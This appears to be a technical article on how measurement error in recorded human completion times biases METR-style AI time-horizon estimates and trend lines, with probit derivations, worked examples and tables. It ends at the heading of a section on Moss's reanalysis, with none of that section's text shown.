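# Measurement error in the difficulty axis of AI capability evaluations

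## Capability curves and where their horizontal positions come from

A capability curve is fitted to data on AI performance against a measure of task difficulty or training scale. The vertical axis usually shows a success rate. The horizontal axis shows the time a human needs for a task, a difficulty score estimated from test results, or the amount of computation used to train the AI. Researchers use these curves to summarize an AI's ability as a single number and to track that number across releases. Both uses depend on the points' horizontal positions, which researchers must estimate. Measurement error in the difficulty axis is the difference between the position of a task or an AI in the data and its correct position.

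The best-known capability curve comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a human. An AI's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Neither measures how long the AI itself works, and AIs are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

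### How METR builds the curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version with public data, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), has 228, in 79 families of related tasks. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems. The tasks take humans from about a second to about 30 hours. A multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that backtests financial trades takes eight hours. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more.

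METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it against the clock. Each timed attempt is a baseline, and the person making it is a baseliner. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of baselines at about four per task. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages them on a log scale. Successes at 30 minutes and 2 hours give 1 hour, where the arithmetic mean would be 75 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable set of successes and used an expert's figure instead. The number in the dataset, whether measured or guessed, is the task's recorded time. A recorded time that someone judged without a successful timed attempt is an estimated time.

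The AI then gets the same instructions, and a program scores its work. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI attempts every task in six independent runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance.

The last step is a logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which METR runs separately for each AI:

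$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task and $t$ is the task's recorded time. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t = h$ the bracket is zero and sigmoid(0) is one half. For each AI, the regression finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most probable. METR also weights each task by the inverse square root of the size of its family, so that many variants of one problem do not dominate the fit.

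Getting the 80% horizon takes a little algebra. The sigmoid reaches 0.8 when its argument is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. Setting $\beta(\ln h - \ln t)$ equal to ln 4 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If $h$ = 137 minutes and, for illustration, $\beta$ = 0.8, then $4^{1.25}$ is 5.66 and the 80% horizon is 137/5.66, or about 24 minutes. This curve predicts success on 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 27% at eight-hour tasks. Its 50% and 80% horizons are close to METR's 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

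The 80% horizon depends on the slope $\beta$ as well as $h$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.6 with $h$ unchanged shortens it from 24 minutes to 14. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

A model with a 50% chance of success at some task length may still always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR found that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Tasks with similar recorded times therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. Some of that difference is real, but some could come from errors in the recorded times, and pass-fail results alone are not enough to separate the two.

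### The horizons so far

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of about seven months. Using the larger task suite of January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for AIs released since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old suite. The change came partly from new estimates for the same AIs. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

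By early 2026 the best AIs were reaching the limit of what the suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

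METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives the main results as a horizon of about one human working week for recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The updated suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than any in the original set.

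### Logarithms, and being wrong by a factor of 3

Both the formula and the trend line use the logarithm of time, for three reasons. First, task lengths range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, so on an ordinary axis every task under ten minutes would sit in the first hundredth of the width. Second, success rates fall fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, a straight line in log time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in success rates averaged over AIs. Third, exponential growth in the horizon becomes a straight line on a log scale, which is easier to fit and to check by eye.

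Equal distances on a log axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 3 is as long as the step from 10 hours to 30. An error by a factor of 3 means that the recorded value is three times too large or too small, so a task recorded at one hour might really take 20 minutes or 3 hours. In natural logarithms, that is an error of plus or minus ln 3, about 1.1, anywhere on the axis. Multiplicative errors in time become additive on the log scale, so statisticians can use the standard tools for additive noise. A typical error of a factor of 3 usually means that one standard deviation on the log scale is ln 3. If the errors are normally distributed on that scale, about two thirds of recorded values lie between a third of the right value and three times it.

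For the AI in the worked example, a task whose recorded time equals the horizon has a predicted success rate of 50%. If the task really takes a third of that time, the rate should be 71%, and if it takes three times as long, 29%.

If the measurements for every task are off by the same factor of 3, all the horizons move by that factor and the doubling time does not change. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 3 amounts to 5.7 months of progress, so the trend line shifts sideways by about half a year. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that their forecast would hold even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10. The argument does not apply to errors that differ from task to task.

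The base of the logarithm is a convention, but it changes the reported slope. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, so their slope is the change per doubling of task length. A slope of 0.8 with natural logarithms is 0.55 with base 2.

### Three horizontal axes

A task's correct position on the difficulty axis is its true human completion time, meaning the average time, on the log scale, that the intended population would need. This can't be observed directly, and METR has only a handful of attempts from which to estimate it, many of them failures. In the original data, 286 of the 558 baselines on the longer tasks succeeded. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. The estimate also depends on who is timed. When METR compared groups of people on changes to its own software, outside contractors took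 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR says its figures suit a new hire or a freelancer better than someone who already knows the project.

**IRT difficulty.** Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, developed for human tests, that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together from who solved what. With AI number $j$ and task number $i$, the one-parameter version is

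$$p_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the AI's ability and $b_i$ the task's difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a_i$, which says how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones:

$$p_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

Ability and difficulty are latent variables, which statisticians infer through a model because nobody can observe them. They have no natural unit or zero. For example, adding 5 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ changes none of the predictions. A difficulty from IRT is an estimate because it is based on a limited number of passes and fails by a limited number of AIs. If every AI solves a task, or none does, the results only bound its difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a framework based on IRT to combine many benchmarks into one scale.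 Nguyen and Fithian point out that such a scale can use far more data than METR's, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

METR's formula has almost the same form, with $\log h$ in place of ability and $\log t$ in place of difficulty. The differences are that METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the AIs' results, and attaches the slope to the AI instead of the task. One can test whether log human time is a good stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data the shape of the curve relating AI difficulty to human time, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On that evidence, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of 10.

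**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training an AI, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each point on this axis is an AI, not a task, so an error in one position shifts all of that AI's results. For today's language models, a common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) used for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. An AI with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of leading systems often publish neither number. Outsiders then estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Errors in these factors also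 multiply, so if outsiders assume 45% utilisation when it was 30%, and twice as many chips as the developer used, their estimate is too high by a factor of 3.

### Positions taken as exact

The standard fit includes none of this uncertainty. It treats the recorded time $t$ as known and estimates only $h$ and $\beta$. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR's method does not account for failed human attempts, averages based on very few successes, or the guesswork involved when no human succeeded.

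METR publishes wide confidence intervals, but they don't measure error in the tasks' recorded times. Kwa and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrap, which means they redrew the data at random 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. They redrew task families, then tasks, then the AI's runs. Each task keeps the same recorded time whenever it is drawn, so if that time is wrong, the error is the same in every repetition that includes the task.

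Suppose METR has recorded a task at 4 hours, but its true time is 80 minutes. For the AI in the worked example, the curve gives a 39% chance of success at 4 hours and a 61% chance at 80 minutes, so the AI passes more often than the curve predicts at the recorded time. The regression can fit the extra successes only by changing $h$ or $\beta$. When many tasks have such errors, in both directions, the fitted slope is usually too shallow.

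## What noise in the horizontal axis does to a fitted curve

The flattening is easiest to derive for a straight line. A task has a true position $x$ on the axis and a recorded position $w$. Under classical error, $w = x + u$, where the noise $u$ averages zero and is unrelated to $x$ or to the AI's results. Suppose an outcome $y$ follows the line $y = a + bx$, plus some scatter. An analyst who has only the recorded positions fits the line to $w$ as if it were $x$. Statisticians call this the naive fit.

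Least squares sets the slope to the covariance of $y$ and $w$ divided by the variance of $w$. The noise adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at $b\sigma_x^2$, but it does add to the variance:

$$\text{naive slope} = \frac{b\,\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2} = r\,b$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise. The factor $r$, called the reliability ratio, is the share of the variance in recorded values that comes from the true values. Statisticians call the shrinkage of the slope attenuation. In course notes on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) illustrate it with 50 simulated points whose true slope is 1 and whose noise has the same variance as the true values. Here $r$ is one half, so the naive slope is around 0.5. More data would not correct this, because the naive slope converges to $rb$.

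The line also pivots. If $\mu$ is the average true value, the naive line is

$$E(y \mid w) = a + b\mu + r\,b\,(w - \mu)$$

The fitted line is right at the average difficulty and gets worse with distance from it. A test of whether the slope is zero remains valid, because noise multiplies the true slope by $r$ and so leaves a zero slope at zero, but noise makes a real slope harder to detect. Carroll and Ruppert refer readers to Fuller's 1987 textbook for the theory of fitting straight lines. Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues cover curves in *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models*, the standard text.

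The reliability ratio depends on both the range of the tasks and the quality of the timing. Carroll and Ruppert show this with two nutrition studies that used the same questionnaire, one on nurses around Boston and one on a national sample. The variance of the differences between paired measurements, which reflects only noise, was almost the same in both (47 and 45). The variance of the sums, which also reflects real differences between people, was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample. If the pairs are repeat answers to one questionnaire, the reliability ratios are about 0.53 and 0.74. Likewise, noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings gives $r$ = 0.88 in a task suite whose true times have a standard deviation of 4 doublings, but only 0.5 if the true times also have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. An analyst who drops the short tasks to concentrate on the relevant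 ones therefore narrows the range and makes the attenuation worse.

### Why the longest tasks are mostly overestimates

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that truly take 4 hours and 20 that truly take 16, and a faulty stopwatch halves or doubles each time with equal probability. On average, 50 of the 4-hour tasks and 10 of the 16-hour tasks are recorded at 8 hours. Five out of six of those 8-hour recordings are overestimates, even though the stopwatch is equally likely to err in either direction, because the suite has more 4-hour tasks than 16-hour tasks.

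This is regression to the mean. If both the true values and the noise follow normal distributions, the average true value of tasks recorded at $w$ is

$$E(x \mid w) = \mu + r\,(w - \mu)$$

With $r$ = 0.8, tasks recorded 5 doublings above the mean are truly 4 doublings above it, on average. For a task recorded far below the mean, the recorded value is usually an underestimate. Substituting this expression into $a + bx$ gives the naive line above, so attenuation and regression to the mean are the same effect. METR likewise wrote in March 2026 that the length estimates for most of the longest tasks in its own suite are probably too high, and that this probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable AIs.

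### From a line to a success curve

A success rate can't follow a straight line, because it has to stay between 0 and 1. An exact result is available if the logistic curve is replaced by a probit curve, which uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. Let $x$ and $w$ now be base-2 logarithms of the true and recorded times, so that one unit is one doubling, and let $h$ be the logarithm of the AI's true 50% horizon. The true curve is

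$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \Phi\big(b\,(h - x)\big)$$

Equivalently, the AI succeeds whenever $b(h - x) + z$ is positive, where $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

Among tasks recorded at $w$, the true value $x$ is normal, with mean $\mu + r(w-\mu)$ and variance $r\sigma_u^2$. It can be written as that mean plus a leftover error $e$. The AI then succeeds whenever

$$b\,\big(h - \mu - r(w - \mu)\big) + (z - b\,e) > 0$$

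The term $z - be$ is again normal, with variance $1 + b^2 r\sigma_u^2$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives the curve that the analyst sees:

$$P(\text{success} \mid w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,\big(h - \mu - r(w-\mu)\big)}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 r \sigma_u^2}}\right)$$

The naive 50% horizon is the value of $w$ that makes the numerator zero:

$$w^* = \mu + \frac{h - \mu}{r}$$

Since $r$ is less than 1, attenuation makes each AI's success curve too flat. The naive fit therefore pushes every horizon away from the suite's average, overstating horizons above the average and understating those below it. It also stretches the differences between AIs' log horizons by a factor of $1/r$, which makes the trend in log horizon against release date look steeper by that factor, so progress appears too fast.

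The naive slope is

$$b_{\text{naive}} = \frac{r\,b}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 r\sigma_u^2}}$$

Noise in the recorded task times flattens a fitted curve more than it flattens a straight line. Tasks with the same recorded time have different true times, and averaging the curve over those differences makes its steep part shallower. The 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon by $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ = 0.84 divided by the slope, so a smaller slope widens the gap between them.

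Noise affects METR's logistic curve in almost the same way as the probit curve, since the two nearly coincide once the slope is rescaled by about 1.7, but the logistic case has no exact formula. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, noise multiplies a logistic slope by approximately $r$ if the effect is small to moderate or the noise is small. In the probit formula, $b^2 r\sigma_u^2$ is then near zero and the root is near 1.

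Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, studied the logistic case in response to investigators on the Framingham Heart Study, which related heart disease to risk factors such as blood pressure. In one group of men aged 45 to 54, about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure readings came from fluctuation within the same person, which gives a reliability ratio of about 0.75. They found that the naive fit generally underestimates the risk of high-risk people and overestimates that of low-risk people. For an AI, the equivalent is a predicted success rate that is too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones.

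### A worked example

All the inputs here are assumptions. The true times average 8 minutes on the log scale ($\mu$ = 3 when times are in minutes) with a standard deviation of 4 doublings, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 30 seconds and 2 hours. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8. The reliability ratio is

$$r = \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 1.5^2} = \frac{16}{18.25} \approx 0.877$$

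Regression to the mean is already strong at the long end. Tasks recorded at 30 hours actually take about 15 hours on average, though about one in four takes longer than 30.

Suppose the naive fit gives an AI a 50% horizon of 12 hours, or 720 minutes. That is 6.49 doublings above 8 minutes. Multiplying by $r$ leaves 5.69 doublings, so the true horizon is $8 \times 2^{5.69}$ = 413 minutes, or 6.9 hours. Even though $r$ is fairly close to 1, the naive figure is 74% too high because the AI's horizon is so far above the suite's average.

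The trend changes less than the horizon estimate does. If true horizons double every 4 months, naive horizons double every 4 × 0.877 = 3.5 months. Both errors make forecasts too early. At the true rate, this AI's successors would need 18 months to go from a horizon of 6.9 hours to one of 160 hours, a working month. The naive fit gives a forecast of 13 months because it starts at 12 hours and has a shorter doubling time.

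If the true slope is $b$ = 0.5 per doubling, the term under the root is 1 + 0.25 × 0.877 × 2.25 = 1.49, and the naive slope is 0.5 × 0.877 / 1.22 = 0.36. The true 80% horizon is then 0.84/0.5 = 1.68 doublings below the 50% horizon, a factor of 3.2. The naive fit puts it 2.35 doublings below, a factor of 5.1. That is within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found in METR's data, so a steeper true curve flattened by noise could produce a gap of that size.

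| True 50% horizon | Naive 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Naive 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 45 seconds | 19 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 6.9 hours | 12 hours | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 22 min |

For the AI with a true horizon of 30 minutes, the naive 80% horizon is 24% too low, because the flattening lowers it and the outward push is too weak to offset this. For the frontier AI the two effects nearly cancel, leaving the estimate 10% too high. They cancel exactly at a true 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore the more accurate number for the frontier AI, but the 80% trend is no more accurate than the 50% trend. If all AIs have the same true slope, the gap between the two naive horizons is constant, so both trends are too steep by the same factor $1/r$.

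Predictions for very long tasks have the largest errors. The frontier AI's true success rate on tasks that take 30 hours is 14%, while the naive curve gives 32%. The 32% is the success rate on tasks *recorded* at 30 hours in this suite, half of which actually take less than about 15 hours. The naive curve can therefore be used to predict results on new tasks from the same source, timed in the same way, but it is wrong about how success varies with true human time and about tasks from other sources.

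### Berkson error

Classical error makes recorded values more spread out than true ones, and Berkson error makes them less spread out. In Berkson error, the recorded value $w$ comes first and the true value $x$ scatters around it: $x = w + e$, with $e$ unrelated to $w$. An experimenter who sets a dial to 50 degrees and gets 49 or 52 is making this kind of error. The statistician Joseph Berkson showed in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950) that ordinary measurement error biases a fitted line, but errors in a value the experimenter controls do not, because $E(x \mid w) = w$ and so there is no regression to the mean to correct.

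A success curve still changes. With Berkson error of variance $\sigma_e^2$, the steps above give

$$P(\text{success} \mid w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,(h - w)}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\sigma_e^2}}\right)$$

Berkson error leaves the 50% point at $h$ and shrinks only the slope. If the noise of 1.5 doublings in the worked example were Berkson error, the frontier AI's fitted 50% horizon would be correct at 6.9 hours, but its fitted 80% horizon would be 1 hour 36 minutes instead of 2 hours 9 minutes. The trend across AIs would be right for the 50% horizon, and also for the 80% horizon if the AIs shared a slope.

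Schafer, Stefanski and Tosteson derived this root in *A Measurement Error Model for Binary and Ordinal Regression* while studying whether nitrogen dioxide makes children wheeze. They had air monitors in the kitchens and bedrooms of 231 children but no measurements of what each child breathed in, so they predicted personal exposure from the room readings, using two other studies that had measured both. They treated true exposure as the prediction plus normal error. The correction changed none of the digits they reported, because the estimated slope was only 0.08 and the prediction error was small. The flattening depends on the product $b\sigma_e$, which is larger for AIs. In the worked example it is 0.75, which cuts the slope by a fifth.

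Whether errors in human times are classical or Berkson matters a great deal for the 50% horizon. Carroll and Ruppert suggest distinguishing the two by how the value was obtained. The error is classical if someone measured the quantity directly and could get a different result by measuring it again, and Berkson if someone assigned a nominal value. A timed baseline is a direct measurement, and a second baseliner would produce a different time, so its error is close to classical.

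Estimated times are harder to classify. Suppose an expert first thinks a task would take 16 hours, but knows that few tasks in the suite are that long and writes down 10. If the expert adjusts well, the true time scatters evenly around the recorded one, which is Berkson error. If the expert writes down 16, the error is classical and the analyst has to shrink the estimate. An analyst who applies a classical correction to times that the expert has already adjusted shrinks them twice and gets a horizon that is too short.

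Assigning tasks to categories also tends to produce Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a parallel in radon research, where researchers gave people without a home measurement the average for their area. If the averages are exact and exposure varies by the same amount within every area, the error is purely Berkson. A task suite that gives every task in a "1 to 4 hours" bin the bin's average time works the same way, provided the average is right and the tasks are in the right bins. If the average comes from a few noisy baselines, or if people misjudge the bin, some of the error is classical.

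The *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (2020), written for epidemiologists, adds a linear error model, in which the scale of recorded values can also be stretched or compressed. Compression is plausible for guessed times, since people may be reluctant to give extreme answers. Suppose that recorded times span only 80% as many doublings as true ones, plus the same noise of 1.5 doublings. The factor that replaces $r$ is then 0.8 × 16 / (0.64 × 16 + 2.25) = 1.02. The compression roughly cancels the attenuation, so the estimated trend across AIs is almost exactly right.

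### The shape and the end of the task suite

The formulas with $r$ assume that true times follow a normal distribution on the log scale. A more general result, which statisticians call Tweedie's formula, holds for any distribution of true times as long as the noise is normal:

$$E(x \mid w) = w + \sigma_u^2\,\frac{d}{dw}\ln f(w)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the density of tasks at the recorded length $w$. The size of the shift depends on how quickly tasks thin out around that length. Where the suite has equal numbers of tasks at each doubling, there is no shift, and the naive 50% horizon is about right even if it is far from the suite's average task length. In the worked example, tasks get about 30% rarer with each doubling around 12 hours, which gives a shift of 0.8 doublings. If they got 50% rarer, the shift would be 1.56 doublings, or nearly a factor of 3. The number of tasks at each length near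 an AI's horizon therefore matters more than the average length across the whole suite.

Task suites have very few tasks at their upper end. METR's has none over 30 hours, so it provides little data on tasks longer than the horizon of an AI with a 12-hour horizon. The fitted curve then depends mostly on shorter tasks and reaches 50% by extrapolation. Noise flattens the curve's slope, which lengthens the estimated horizon when it is near the end of the suite. Suppose the data fix an AI's success rate at 80% for two-hour tasks but barely constrain it for longer ones. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 1 in natural logarithms, the 50% horizon is 8 hours. With a slope of 0.8 it is 11 hours, and with 0.6 it is 20.

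METR showed how sensitive the fitted curve is by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A few failures on very short tasks had made the curve shallower, because a logistic curve gives failure there a probability near zero. Some of those failures may be real lapses, but a hard task whose recorded time is far too short affects the fit in the same way.

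METR also found that noise has much less effect on this AI's 50% horizon if the curves for all AIs are fitted with the same slope. Under the normal model, sharing a slope would not move the crossing points, since noise flattens every curve equally. METR's result suggests that much of the upward bias at the frontier comes from the poorly constrained slope, and less from regression to the mean at the crossing point.

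In unusual suites, noise can make the slope too steep. For a logistic curve through the origin with small errors, Stefanski and Carroll found that the bias can reverse when most cases have very high or very low risk. In their formula, the reversal happens at risks of about 92% and 8%. The equivalent for an AI is a suite with one clump of tasks that it nearly always solves and another that it nearly always fails. Small errors move some tasks toward the middle, where the curve is most sensitive, but don't move any from one clump to the other. The fitted curve then has to be steeper to keep the predicted success rates for the moved tasks near 0 or 1. METR's suite covers the middle of the range for most AIs, so noise is more likely to flatten the slope there, as it ordinarily does.

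*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that classical error also makes a curved relationship look straighter. If the recorded times are noisy, the bends at either end of the flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve of AI difficulty against human time may be sharper than they found.

### Noise that grows with task length

The noise probably differs between tasks. METR relies on guesses for most of its longest tasks, and it treats guesses as noisier than timed baselines. With the worked example's other assumptions unchanged, a naive horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a true horizon of 9.2 hours if the noise is 1 doubling, and 4.9 hours if it is 2 doublings.

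Now suppose the noise is 1 doubling around half an hour and 2 doublings around 12 hours. An older AI with a true horizon of 30 minutes gets a naive horizon of 33 minutes, and a newer one with a true horizon of 4.9 hours gets 12 hours. The naive fit therefore shows 4.5 doublings of progress instead of 3.3, so a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 2.9. Uniform noise would have given 3.8 months at 1 doubling and 3.2 months at 2 doublings. The varying noise shortens the estimate more than either because the bias grows between the two AIs. With more AIs in between, progress at a constant rate would look like acceleration.

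This calculation is rough because it treats every task as a draw from the same distribution. If METR mainly guesses the times of long tasks, those guesses should shrink toward the average for long tasks rather than toward 8 minutes. The direction of the error is still a reason for caution when a trend appears to speed up just as AIs reach tasks that nobody has timed.

### Errors connected to the AI's results

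All these derivations assume that once a task's true time is known, its recorded time carries no further information about whether the AI will succeed. Statisticians call such error nondifferential. For blood pressure the assumption is reasonable, as Carroll and Ruppert argue, because two days' readings hardly say anything about heart disease beyond what the long-term average says. Differential error breaks the assumption. In the straight-line case, the covariance of $y$ and $w$ becomes

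$$\operatorname{cov}(y, w) = b\,\sigma_x^2 + \operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, w)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the outcome that true time does not explain. The extra term can have either sign.

Differential error could enter a task suite in several ways. An expert who has seen AIs solve a task may guess a shorter human time for it. A baseliner who secretly uses an AI assistant will be fastest on the tasks that AIs do well. Staff may also recheck a time only when a result looks odd, such as a strong AI failing a two-minute task. Rechecking only those times removes errors that contradict the curve but leaves errors that agree with it. In all these cases, recorded times are too short for tasks that AIs solve or too long for tasks that they fail, which makes the curve steeper and works against attenuation.

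A fault in the task can have the opposite effect. If the scoring program wrongly fails correct solutions to a short task, and this leaves METR with no successful human times to average, METR uses an expert's guess of how long the task takes. An expert who does not know about the fault may guess 10 minutes for a task that no AI can pass. The AIs' results then count as failures on a short task, where failures flatten the curve most.

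Carroll and Ruppert point out that testing for differential error requires validation data, a subset of cases where the true value is known. Human completion times have no such subset, because the true time is an average over a population that nobody can time in full. *Reflection on modern methods* (2020), a review of common myths about measurement error, advises researchers not to claim to know the size or even the direction of measurement error's effect without a formal correction or a quantitative bias analysis. For time horizons, an upward bias at the frontier is a good default expectation if most of the error is classical and unrelated to the AIs' results. Repeated baselines can measure the size of the noise but can't establish that it is unrelated to what the AIs can do.

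## Deciding which success rate the curve should report

In the worked example, the correction lowers the frontier AI's success rate at 30 hours from 32% to 14%. The corrected rate helps someone who wants to know how the AI does on tasks that truly take humans 30 hours, but it misleads someone who wants to predict how the AI will do on the next task in the suite. An analyst therefore has to choose which quantity to estimate before deciding whether noise has biased the curve.

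### Three curves for one AI

Tasks that take humans equally long can differ in how hard they are for an AI. Let $x$ and $w$ again be the base-2 logarithms of a task's true and recorded times, and let $v$ be its difficulty offset: how much harder it is for AIs than the average task of the same true time, in doublings. A one-hour task with $v = 1$ is as hard for an AI as an average two-hour task. If $p(x, v)$ is an AI's chance of success on a task with true time $x$ and offset $v$, there are three curves to choose from:

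$$\text{recorded-time: } E[\,p(x,v) \mid w\,] \qquad \text{marginal: } E[\,p(x,v) \mid x\,] \qquad \text{typical: } p(x, 0)$$

The recorded-time curve gives the success rate on a new task whose recorded time is $w$. Nguyen and Fithian define METR's success curve this way, and the time horizon as its inverse. An ordinary fit estimates the recorded-time curve without correction for noise. The marginal curve averages over all tasks with the same true time, whether they are easy or hard for an AI. The typical curve describes only tasks of average difficulty for their length.

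If the offsets are normal with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and have nothing to do with $x$ or the timing noise, the probit formulas of the worked example extend to all three. Let $c$ be the slope of the typical curve:

$$\text{typical: } \Phi\big(c\,(h - x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{marginal: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,(h-x)}{\sqrt{1 + c^2\sigma_v^2}}\right)$$

$$\text{recorded-time: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\big(h-\mu-r(w-\mu)\big)}{\sqrt{1 + c^2(\sigma_v^2 + r\sigma_u^2)}}\right)$$

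The "true" slope $b$ in the worked example was the marginal one, $c/\sqrt{1 + c^2\sigma_v^2}$. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the same as the timing noise. Then $b$ = 0.5 corresponds to $c$ = 0.76, and the frontier AI has these results:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate at 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-time | 12 hours | 2 h 22 min | 32% |
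| Marginal | 6.9 hours | 2 h 9 min | 14% |
| Typical | 6.9 hours | 3 h 11 min | 5% |

The marginal and typical curves cross 50% at the same length because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out there. They don't cancel out at 80%, where an easier task can raise the AI's success rate by at most 20 points but a harder one can lower it by up to 80.

### Wrong times and hard tasks

Points on a plot of AI success against recorded time scatter both because some recorded times are wrong and because some tasks are harder or easier for the AI than their length suggests. Suppose two tasks are both recorded at one hour and the AI fails both. The first usually takes people three hours, but the only person timed on it had fixed a similar bug the week before. The second does take people an hour, but it depends on reading a chart, which the AI does badly. Timing ten more people on each task would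 move the first to about three hours and leave the second at about one.

Repeated runs show the total scatter in success rates across tasks. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if every task near an AI's horizon had a 50% success rate, and 50% of the time if the AI always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third is 50%, two runs both succeed about 42% of the time, so most of the variation lies between tasks. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted success rates.

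Repeated runs can't separate timing errors from difficulty offsets, because both stay the same each time the AI attempts the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared ordinary success curves with curves for succeeding twice in a row. The estimates imply that requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a median factor of about 1.7 on tasks with timed baselines and 2.0 on tasks with estimated times. Zhao lists measurement error and a different mix of tasks as possible reasons for the difference, but could not establish either.

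Mistaking one kind of scatter for the other can cause a large error in the corrected horizon. In the worked example, the two kinds together have a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings. An analyst who treated all of it as classical timing error would compute a reliability ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.88, and would reduce the 12-hour horizon to 4 hours instead of 6.9.

### Moss's reanalysis
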